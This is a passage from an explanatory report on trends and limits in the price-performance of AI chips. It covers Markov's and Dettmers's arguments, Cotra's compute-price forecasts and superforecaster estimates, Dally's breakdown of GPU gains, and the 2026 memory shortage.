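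Building upwards shortens the wires, but Markov uses a 1988 result by David Fisher to show that the benefit is limited. Suppose a calculation takes *T* steps on a single processor. Because signals travel at a finite speed, a flat array of processors needs at least about *T*^(1/3) steps, however many processors it has, and a solid block needs at least about *T*^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, a trillion-step calculation would need at least 10,000 steps in the flat array and 1,000 in the block. Unlimited stacking lowers the minimum time tenfold in this example, and a fixed number of layers gives no lasting advantage as problems grow.

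Engineers must also lay out and verify each design, and a new technology needs new software for both jobs. Markov notes that the lack of such software has held back analogue chips. Finally, most programs mix many kinds of work. If an optical device did 90 percent of a program's work instantly, the program would run only ten times faster.

This last objection is weaker for neural networks, which spend most of their arithmetic on a single operation, but the argument about wires is stronger because they have to fetch huge quantities of stored numbers. Markov's history also gives some reason to doubt a firm end date for silicon. Under a standard rule of optics, it seemed impossible to print anything smaller than about 69 nanometres with the industry's 193-nanometre light. Engineers got around this by deliberately distorting the pattern so that the blurred image came out right. In the roadmap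 of the time, Moore's law had another 10 to 20 years left and would end between 2024 and 2034.

### Running out of ideas

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, predicts that the real cost of useful computing will flatten out even without a hard physical limit. It argues that people in every industry try many methods and settle on the cheapest good one, and that chip makers have been doing this for over 60 years. They have already considered and rejected X-ray printing twice, for example, so a start-up that proposes it today has probably not found a cheap improvement that everyone else missed.

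One commenter replied that much of this argument assumes that anything possible would already exist. The criticism is fair, since the same reasoning would have ruled out many past inventions. The argument is stronger as a claim about probabilities, because decades of well-funded research leave fewer easy discoveries to make.

The post's argument that AI is unlikely to revolutionise chip design is less convincing. It rests on the fact that arranging a chip's circuits is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But designers don't need a perfect answer to every case. Markov points out that some NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions, and describes an optimisation method that cut the power use of Intel chips by 30 percent. The post's better argument is that each such improvement happens only once.

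Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making neural networks work with fewer bits, takes that idea furthest. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and have since relied on a series of one-off additions: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, stacked memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Going below 4 bits would mean trading off speed against memory use. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the efficiency of moving data falls steeply with distance, so a chip could easily be capable of far more arithmetic than its memory can supply data for.

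The 2018 date does not fit the price data, since the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen quickly since 2023, even after Epoch AI's correction for shorter number formats. The claim about memory fits much better. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year and found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data, rose by 30 percent a year. Prices rose almost as fast, so bandwidth per dollar improved by only 5.6 percent a year, a doubling every 13 years. Bandwidth often limits how fast a language model can write an answer, so cheaper arithmetic is worth less for that work than it seems. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the shift to shorter number formats can continue.

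Responding to the idea of a hardware wall in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), the company's Dan Fu argued that programs waste much of what today's chips can do, and that designing software and hardware together could yield another tenfold improvement. That would equal 3.3 more doublings without smaller transistors, but it too would be a one-time gain.

### What should happen between 2030 and 2040

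On this view, computing could still get cheaper for some years after chips stop improving. Splitting Infinity predicts that chip-making knowledge would spread until, about ten years later, any country could match the best factories, and that competition would then push down prices. Buyers would also keep chips for decades, because nothing better would replace them. But the post estimates that energy makes up 5 to 10 percent of a data centre's costs, so unless chips also used less energy, computing would become only 10 to 20 times cheaper even if everything else were free.

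These savings make the view harder to test. In the Hobbhahn and Besiroglu model, extra cores roughly double a GPU's speed between 2030 and 2033. Ajeya Cotra expects savings from a mature industry to multiply FLOP per dollar by eight, including a factor of two from keeping chips longer. Together, these gains would make FLOP per dollar about 16 times higher, as much as a decade of doubling every 2.5 years. A fair test therefore has to separate better chips from cheaper or longer-lasting ones, and hold numerical precision fixed.

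| Measure | If progress stops soon after shrinking | If it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest GPU at 32 bits, without tensor cores | level by 2035, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less | about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by 2040 |
| FLOP/s from a given area of silicon | doubles by 2033, then flat | still rising in the late 2030s |
| FLOP/s per dollar, 2030 to 2040 | up to 8 times higher | 16 times higher |
| Working life of an AI chip | grows to a decade or more | stays at a few years |

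People who hold this view disagree about the timing. The blog Splitting Infinity forecasts at least 25 more years of improvements, so continued progress in the 2030s would count against Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's forecast but not the blog's. In Constantin's pessimistic scenario, GPU speed rises a hundredfold by 2030 and then stays flat until 2040. Dettmers's prediction can be tested soonest, because he expects the gains from better-designed racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027. Nvidia projects that its Rubin racks will generate text for one model at a tenth of the previous generation's cost. A similar drop from the racks that follow Rubin would contradict Dettmers.

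## The view that many doublings remain, but a fixed number

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast allows far more progress than the views that end it in the 2030s, but still limits it. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the price of computing to estimate when transformative AI, AI that remakes the economy, might arrive. In her model, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after about six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that computing improved by twice as many orders of magnitude between the 1960s and the 2020s.

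### The rate and the ceiling

The doubling time of 2.5 years was a compromise. Progress had been slower from 2008 to 2018, and Cotra thought this probably reflected diminishing returns in chip-making. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology, so she did not want to project one slow decade over most of a century. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, also seemed to fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

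The model starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and never exceeds 10²⁴. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷)) ≈ 21

If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it would reach the ceiling in about 2078. Without a ceiling, it would double 30 times by 2100, so the ceiling would make computing in that year about 400 times as expensive as it would otherwise be.

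### Better chips first, then cheaper ones

For roughly the first 20 years, Cotra listed where the gains might come from:

3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

The factor of three comes from more efficient transistors. The factor of six comes from two changes that tailor chips to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a GPU at the time, and Cotra estimated that placing memory closer to the arithmetic could cut the total cost by a factor of about three. For example, if data movement makes up 80 percent of the cost, cutting it to a sixth leaves 20 percent for arithmetic and 13 percent for movement, or a third of the original total. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives the remaining factor of two.

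The last three factors are savings from research costs, sale prices and scale as the industry matures. Together they amount to three doublings. All three depend on slower technical progress, so *Transformative AI and Compute* predicts that hardware will get better first and cheaper later. If technical progress stalled, prices would begin to fall as a result.

A 144-fold gain is 7.2 doublings, or one every 2.8 years over 20 years, which is slightly slower than the headline rate. The list accounts for only about a third of the 20 doublings in the forecast. For the rest, Cotra pointed to unknown improvements in silicon and a possible switch to other hardware. She thought optical computing was the nearest candidate, and that three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing were more distant. Cotra would bet that price-performance will eventually pass silicon's plateau, perhaps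 by several orders of magnitude, according to passages from the report collected in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

Until about 2040, the forecast describes improvements to silicon. After that, like Kurzweil's, it mostly relies on a new technology taking over, but the two differ on how far that technology can go. Reaching the forecast's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar would require using far less energy per operation than any AI chip does today. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, so even if the chips were free, each operation could use at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

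Cotra called her price forecasts the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. Her forecasts for the years up to about 2040 felt solid to her, but those for later years felt much murkier.

She revised it within two years. The new starting point for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times the old one, for three reasons. The A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the older chip she had used. Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price. Training programs were using about half of a chip's peak speed, up from about a third. Only the first and last reasons were technical progress. The combined correction equaled eight years of growth at her doubling rate. If the ceiling stays where it was, the higher starting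 point leaves 18 doublings instead of 21.

### Room in density and in software

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on computer hardware, argued in 2021 that transistors could still shrink a great deal. Transistor density on the leading process had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, despite repeated predictions that the trend would end. Nvidia's GPUs of the time had about 5 × 10⁷ transistors per square millimetre, and the industry's roadmap implied about 10⁹ by 2028, a 20-fold gain, or 4.3 doublings.

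Veedrac then considered stacking transistors in layers. A block 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres tall, with 100 layers at the 2028 density, would hold about 100 trillion transistors. It would use some two billion atoms per transistor, because most of its height would be inactive material. A transistor at the 2028 density covers a square about 120 atoms wide. If it were also 120 atoms tall, and wiring and power delivery took up nine times its volume, it would need about 20 million atoms in all. The block could then hold 100 times as many transistors, or 6.6 more doublings.

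Veedrac gave no date for the last step, and dense stacks still have the problems of cost and heat that Feynman's argument did not resolve. Veedrac answered that small structures need not be expensive, because living cells build them very cheaply, and suggested that printing methods that stamp a pattern onto a surface might build some of them cheaply too. Veedrac later acknowledged that the essay should have dealt with energy efficiency.

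In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Charles Leiserson and colleagues (2020) looked for gains in software, algorithms and chip architecture instead. Their main example was a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers. Written simply in Python, a convenient but slow language, it took about seven hours on a computer with 18 cores. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster, and using all the cores brought the total gain to 366 times. Tailoring the program to the computer's memory and special instructions raised the gain to more than 60,000 times, and the job finished in under half a second.

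Much ordinary software probably has this kind of waste, but AI training has less. If a training program reaches half of a chip's peak speed, as Cotra estimated in 2022, perfect code could at most double the speed of the same calculation on the same chip. A better algorithm isn't bound by that limit because it can reduce the amount of calculation needed, but AI forecasters count that gain separately from the price of computing.

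### The superforecasters' prices

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters forecast what the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor would be at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

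Hadshar converted the answers into Cotra's units. The median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the forecast for 2050 implied a doubling every 4.1 years. The table extends each forecast at its own steady rate, so the superforecasters' 2030 figures are interpolated between their 2024 and 2050 answers. The low and high rows mark a 90 percent range.

| Forecast | Doubling time | FLOP per dollar, 2024 or 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
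|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2.5 years | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2.5 years | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Superforecasters, low | 7.5 years | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Superforecasters, median | 4.1 years | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Superforecasters, high | 2.6 years | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

Part of the gap arises because the question used retail prices at release, whereas Cotra's revised figure used the discounted prices that large companies get. The question also left out gains specific to machine learning, such as shorter number formats. The main disagreement about the longer run was whether a new technology such as optical computing would lower prices. One team thought such a technology could restore a doubling time of one to two years after 2040. Others expected physical limits, a war over Taiwan or weaker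 demand for efficient chips to slow progress.

### How the forecasts have done

The superforecasters' price forecasts were out of date almost immediately, and those for 2024 were worse than prices buyers could already get. The AMD gaming card that Epoch AI identified in 2023 provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the median forecast for the end of 2024 and nearly three times the top of the range. It also slightly exceeded the low forecast for 2050. Much of the error came from bad data. Many forecasters started from an old Wikipedia table that omitted newer chips, and Hadshar quotes one team admitting that five of its eight members used faulty figures.

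Cotra's 2020 starting point was also much too low, but her revised forecast is probably close. Google's TPU v6e, run for four years at a third of its peak speed, performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per dollar of chip price. Halving that to allow for the shorter numbers gives about 10¹⁹, compared with the 5 × 10¹⁸ that her revised forecast implies for 2026. Including the cost of electricity, networking and the building would bring the chip's figure down towards hers. The rate of improvement she forecast has also been reasonably accurate. It matches the trend in GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and is slower than the 1.7-year doubling time of AI chips since 2023.

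The individual items on her list are less reassuring. Chip makers have already taken the gain from 8-bit arithmetic and moved on to 4-bit. The cheaper stage has not begun, since Nvidia still releases new designs quickly and its fastest GPUs have become more expensive. More importantly, we can infer little about the ceiling from rapid progress so far. If the number of doublings is fixed, faster progress only uses them up sooner. Eighteen doublings from 2025 would last until 2070 at Cotra's rate, but only until about 2056 at the recent one.

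Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post reviewing Cotra's report, also judges her forecasts of prices and spending to be close. Her large error was in expecting better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the gain was about 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her forecast implied, and the algorithm error accounts for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold gap.

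Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because she expected slower progress on a broader and less clearly defined task. Later research found that progress is much faster at the frontier, because researchers have already made most of the easy improvements on simple tasks.

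The superforecasters underestimated AI itself by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 24.6 percent. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. This gives some support to Cotra's approach to prices, at least over a few years.

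### How far AI dates depend on hardware prices

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually be cheap enough for almost any route to AI, even one as absurd as simulating all of animal evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that continued progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date.

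The comparison with a meteor is weak, because a collision this century is very unlikely, while many engineers expect Moore's law to end this century. Cotra also set a ceiling on progress, so she did not assume it would be endless. But the objection is right that the results depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms into the model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 percent. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect, followed by slower growth in price-performance.

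Other inputs can move the date just as far. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* made a similar substitution in a model by Epoch AI, changing only spending and algorithmic progress and not the hardware price forecast. The median date moved from 2036 to 2065. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2023 successor to Cotra's model that was recalculated with measured growth rates. Its date moved earlier, from 2043 to 2030, even though its original price forecast had been nearly right.

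The doubling times of all three inputs show why prices now matter less than Cotra expected. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates for prices and spending and a 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms.

| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters, from 2024 | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.55 years |
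| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.55 years |
| Share of growth due to price-performance | about a third | about a quarter | about a seventh |

If hardware prices stopped falling, growth in effective compute that would otherwise take ten years would take about 15 at Cotra's rates. At recent rates, it would take only about 11.6 years, provided that spending kept growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

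Evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At Cotra's revised price for 2025, 10²⁶ operations cost about $26 million, a small fraction of the $1 billion that her 2020 report allowed for the largest training run in 2025. A company with billions to spend would probably not have cancelled such a run if chips had cost twice as much. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's models have usually been too high, so estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on them may be too low.

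Hardware prices still matter because labs use their chips for more than final training runs, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Prices would matter more once spending could grow no faster than the economy. At today's rates, improvements in price-performance would then supply about a quarter of the remaining growth, and a larger share if algorithmic progress slowed.

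## Is price-performance still doubling, and where do the gains come from?

Price-performance is still doubling, roughly every two to two and a half years by most measures. Published estimates range from 1.7 to nearly 3 years, mainly because researchers choose different chips and count different kinds of arithmetic. Most of the recent gain comes from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, and engineers can repeat only some of the methods behind it.

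### Three measurements

Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs counted each model once, regardless of sales. Its faster rate for GPUs used in machine learning comes from only 26 models and is too uncertain to show a real difference from the overall trend. For the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.95 years, significantly slower than the overall trend. For the 91 GPUs that also had 16-bit figures, 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, so lower precision did not yet seem to change the rate much.

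Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which do most AI work. From 2007 to 2025, speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year at 16 bits and 31 percent at 32 bits. They treated ordinary cores and tensor cores as a single series, because both take up space on the same chip. Epoch AI's earlier studies separated the two and found growth of about 30 percent a year at 16 bits, but separating them hides the jump in speed when tensor cores arrived. The newer study's weakness is its price data. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips and large buyers negotiate their own, so the researchers had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the speed-per-dollar calculation. They also did not adjust for inflation; doing so would make both rates slightly higher.

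For its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI weighted chips by how much buyers spent on them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it combined 24 kinds of AI chip:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

This average grew by 49 percent a year overall, but by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the older H100 and H200 in new orders.

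| Measurement | Chips | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 32-bit | 470, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in AI papers, 32-bit | 26, 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| Epoch AI, best value each month, 32-bit | 57, 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.0 years | – |
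| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.5 years | – |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.4–2.3 |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals for the study of 470 GPUs and a 90 percent interval for the 2026 analysis.

An average weighted by spending can rise without any new chip when buyers switch to better existing ones. Google's TPU v6e offered the best value in the series from its first appearance in the third quarter of 2024 through the end of 2025. The fitted rate also slightly overstates progress. Between the first quarter and the last, the average rose 2.5-fold, or about 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because the average barely moved at either end of the period and climbed quickly in between.

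In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still put the doubling time across chip generations since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, and described Blackwell as continuing that trend. The 1.7-year figure probably reflects one good generation and how quickly buyers adopted it.

### Does counting bits remove the gain from lower precision?

The 2026 analysis corrects for precision by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. US export rules use the same measure and take a chip's highest score in any number format. The correction is exact only if halving the bit length doubles the speed, as it does on most chips.

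Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, shows both how well weighting operations by bit length works and where it fails. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the weighted performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. The P100's shortest number format was 16 bits, and the GB300's is 4, so counting every operation equally would make the gain four times larger, or about 150-fold.

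It does not remove everything. Del Sozzo and colleagues give figures for the B300, which uses the same generation of chip in a different kind of server. It performs 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, a threefold increase for half the length:

8-bit score: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
4-bit score: 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

The 4-bit score is 56 percent higher than the 8-bit score. If the same gap holds for the GB300, a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic gets about 24 times the value of a P100 instead of 37 times. Over nine years, that is a doubling every 2.0 years instead of every 1.7.

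The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so how it is scored affects the whole trend. Scoring it at 8 bits and refitting Epoch AI's quarterly data lowers the growth rate from 49 percent to about 40 percent a year, a doubling every 2.1 years. That is almost the same as the 16-bit trend for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007. Much of the apparent acceleration since 2023 therefore comes from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

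How much that arithmetic is worth to buyers depends on the job. Nvidia makes 4-bit numbers more accurate by cutting off rare extreme values, which leaves more of the 16 available levels for the common ones, and by giving every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that cutting off the extremes makes four bits almost as good as six. The scale factor raises the storage for each number to 4.5 bits. A 4-bit operation is worth more than half an 8-bit one for a model that works well in this format, but it is useless for a calculation that needs more precision.

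### More arithmetic from each transistor

The GB300 example also shows how much of the gain came from cheaper transistors. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, or about 14 times as many for 5.5 times the price. Performance per dollar is the product of two factors:

transistors per dollar × performance per transistor ≈ 2.5 × 15 ≈ 37

The first factor accounted for only a quarter of the doublings, and the second for the rest. The first factor is calculated from the price of the finished chip, which includes memory, packaging and profit. Even if transistors had become no cheaper, the GB300 would still have offered about 15 times the performance per dollar of a P100.

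Dally (2024) calculates in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* that the peak speed of an Nvidia GPU rose about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024, and he breaks that gain down by source. The figure isn't adjusted for price, and it compares 32-bit operations in 2012 with less precise 4-bit operations in 2024.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 | two more halvings at most |
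| Instructions that multiply whole matrices | 12.5 | 3.6 | almost used up |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 1.6 | yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | only if networks contain more usable zeros |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one GPU | 2 | 1.0 | yes, but the buyer pays for more silicon |

Shorter numbers helped so much because a chip multiplies as people do by hand, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally credits the move from 32 bits to 8 with a factor of 16, and the move to 4 bits with another factor of two. Designers could halve the length only twice more, which would bring it to a single bit. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go even that far, and thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision have already been made.

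Matrix instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each fetch. In Dally's example, which uses figures for an old 45 nm process, fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single multiplication and addition takes only 1.5, or about 5 percent of the total. A tensor core instruction also needs only one fetch, but it performs 128 operations that together use 110 picojoules, which raises the share spent on arithmetic to nearly 80 percent. Dally puts the overhead in current GPUs at about 11 percent, so removing it would bring only a small further gain.

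The factor of three from manufacturing is the gain in performance per watt that Dally measured between "28 nm" and "4 nm" processes, whose names suggest a factor of seven. Over 12 years, that is one doubling every seven and a half years.

Skipping zeros is the least dependable gain. Nvidia's circuits double their peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, but a network that does not fit this pattern gains nothing. Dally admitted in his talk that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the two joined pieces of silicon as one GPU. Packaging can still lower costs indirectly, since smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect. It also lets designers place memory very close to the arithmetic circuits.

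The most recent step relied heavily on gains that are hard to repeat. The earlier version of this breakdown, in Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), explained a thousandfold gain up to Nvidia's H100. The next chip, the B200, was five times faster at peak. Comparing the two versions shows that 4-bit numbers and a second piece of silicon each contributed a factor of two, and better manufacturing a factor of 1.2. Matrix instructions, the second-largest source of the earlier gains, contributed nothing to this step.

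Dally still expects about another tenfold improvement in efficiency from sparser networks, better number formats and less movement of data. That would be 3.3 doublings, or about seven years of progress at the recent rate. The forecast comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, but its engineers have found such improvements repeatedly, and some of the remaining ideas do not need shorter numbers. One is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. In Dally's example, this also cuts the largest rounding error from 13 percent to 9 percent.

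### What the buyer pays for

Transistors are also a small part of a chip's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, at $2,900 and advanced packaging at $1,100. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounts for less than 15 percent of the production cost. The estimated profit margin is about 80 percent, which implies a selling price of about $32,000.

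If the silicon for the arithmetic doubled in price, Nvidia's production cost would rise by less than $960. Passing on just that increase would raise the buyer's price by about 3 percent, which a modest improvement in the design would outweigh. Computation can therefore keep getting cheaper for years while transistor costs stay flat or rise, provided that designers keep finding ways to get more from each transistor.

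Lower profit margins could also make computing cheaper. If competition forced Nvidia to sell the B200 at production cost, performance per dollar would rise fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. This could happen only once, and the real potential is smaller. Production cost excludes research, and Dally says that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in larger systems, probably at lower margins.

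Margins also distort comparisons between companies. In the 2026 analysis, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB200, which uses the same generation of chip as the B200, has 1.8 times. But the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's profit, while the Google price is roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Cutting the GB200's price to a fifth would raise its figure to about 9 times. On these figures, Google's advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin, not from cheaper technology. Customers who rent TPUs from Google also pay a margin, which the analysis leaves out.

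### What peak speed leaves out

All these measurements use the maximum speeds that manufacturers advertise. Their largest omission is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory. A language model can process many words of a prompt at once, reusing each stored number. But it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read every stored number the model uses.

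The B200 can perform 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers without skipping zeros, and can read 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. To run at peak speed, it must do 1,250 operations for each byte it reads. A byte holds two 4-bit numbers, and generating text for a single user takes only one multiplication and one addition per number. That makes four operations per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3 percent of its peak speed. An operator can serve hundreds of users together and share each read among them, but every user then waits longer for each word, and the chip must still read each conversation's stored context separately.

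No single number ranks chips correctly for every job. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared AI chips from several companies and found that the best hardware depended on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests handled together. Groq's chips, for example, deliver only about a ninth as much arithmetic per area of silicon as the H100, but have much faster memory for their size.

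Peak speed can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so they do not give a trend per dollar, but they suggest that recent chips have improved more at running agents than their arithmetic speed alone indicates.

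Software greatly affects how much of a chip's peak speed a buyer gets. Dally reported that programmers made the H100 run standard AI tests two and a half to three times faster within six months of its first results, without changing the hardware. However, Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates peak speeds at a clock rate that a GPU can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot.

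A chip also needs a server, a network and a building. These add substantially to the cost and are not included in chip prices, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year, their power use 2.0-fold, and their performance per watt 1.34-fold. These rates imply that performance per dollar of hardware grew by a third or somewhat more each year, similar to the trend for chips alone.

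Epoch AI finds that performance per watt has improved about as fast as performance per dollar, so a dollar's worth of AI chips still draws roughly as much power as before.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's sales data end in December 2025, just before memory costs began to push up AI hardware prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the memory shortage developed. In late 2024 and early 2025, chip makers could not get enough advanced packaging. As packaging capacity grew, memory became the bottleneck. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, partly because each new chip needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, up from 141 in the H200. All three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through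 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of these four companies' spending on chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the share spent on the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed near 13 percent. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion included about $25 billion for higher component prices, which added roughly 15 percent to the $165 billion the same equipment would otherwise have cost. Meta raised its planned spending by $10 billion and also cited component prices.

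In August 2026, Nvidia's largest customers learned that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of memory prices, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026). A 15 percent increase cancels about a fifth of a doubling in price-performance, or four to six months of normal progress. This setback is small compared with the gain from a new generation of chips.

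Rental prices rose faster. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, 22 percent more than a month before, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price of a four-year-old chip would normally be falling, but companies that could not get enough of the newest chips were renting older ones instead. A B200 cost $6.75 an hour, about 2.1 times as much as an H100. According to Nvidia's specifications, it is 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so customers who switched to it got only about 20 percent more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar, and most of the gain from the better chip went to its owners.

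These prices are too erratic to reveal a trend. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers and falling rental prices.

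New factories will probably relieve the shortage eventually, but memory's growing share of chip costs could be a more lasting problem. If memory makes up 63 percent of a chip's production cost and doesn't get cheaper, making every other component free would cut the total by a factor of only 1.6. Designers can still spread the cost of memory over more arithmetic, as they have so far. But for a model that spends most of its time reading from memory, the price of computing depends largely on the price of memory.

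## Can silicon chips still become denser and cheaper per transistor?

Engineers are running out of easy ways to get more arithmetic from each transistor, so it matters more whether transistors themselves can still get cheaper. A chip factory charges its customers by the wafer, which gives a simple formula:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ working transistors on the wafer

The table applies it to an invented wafer with room for 60 large chips.

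| Process | Wafer price | Working chips | Transistors per chip | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
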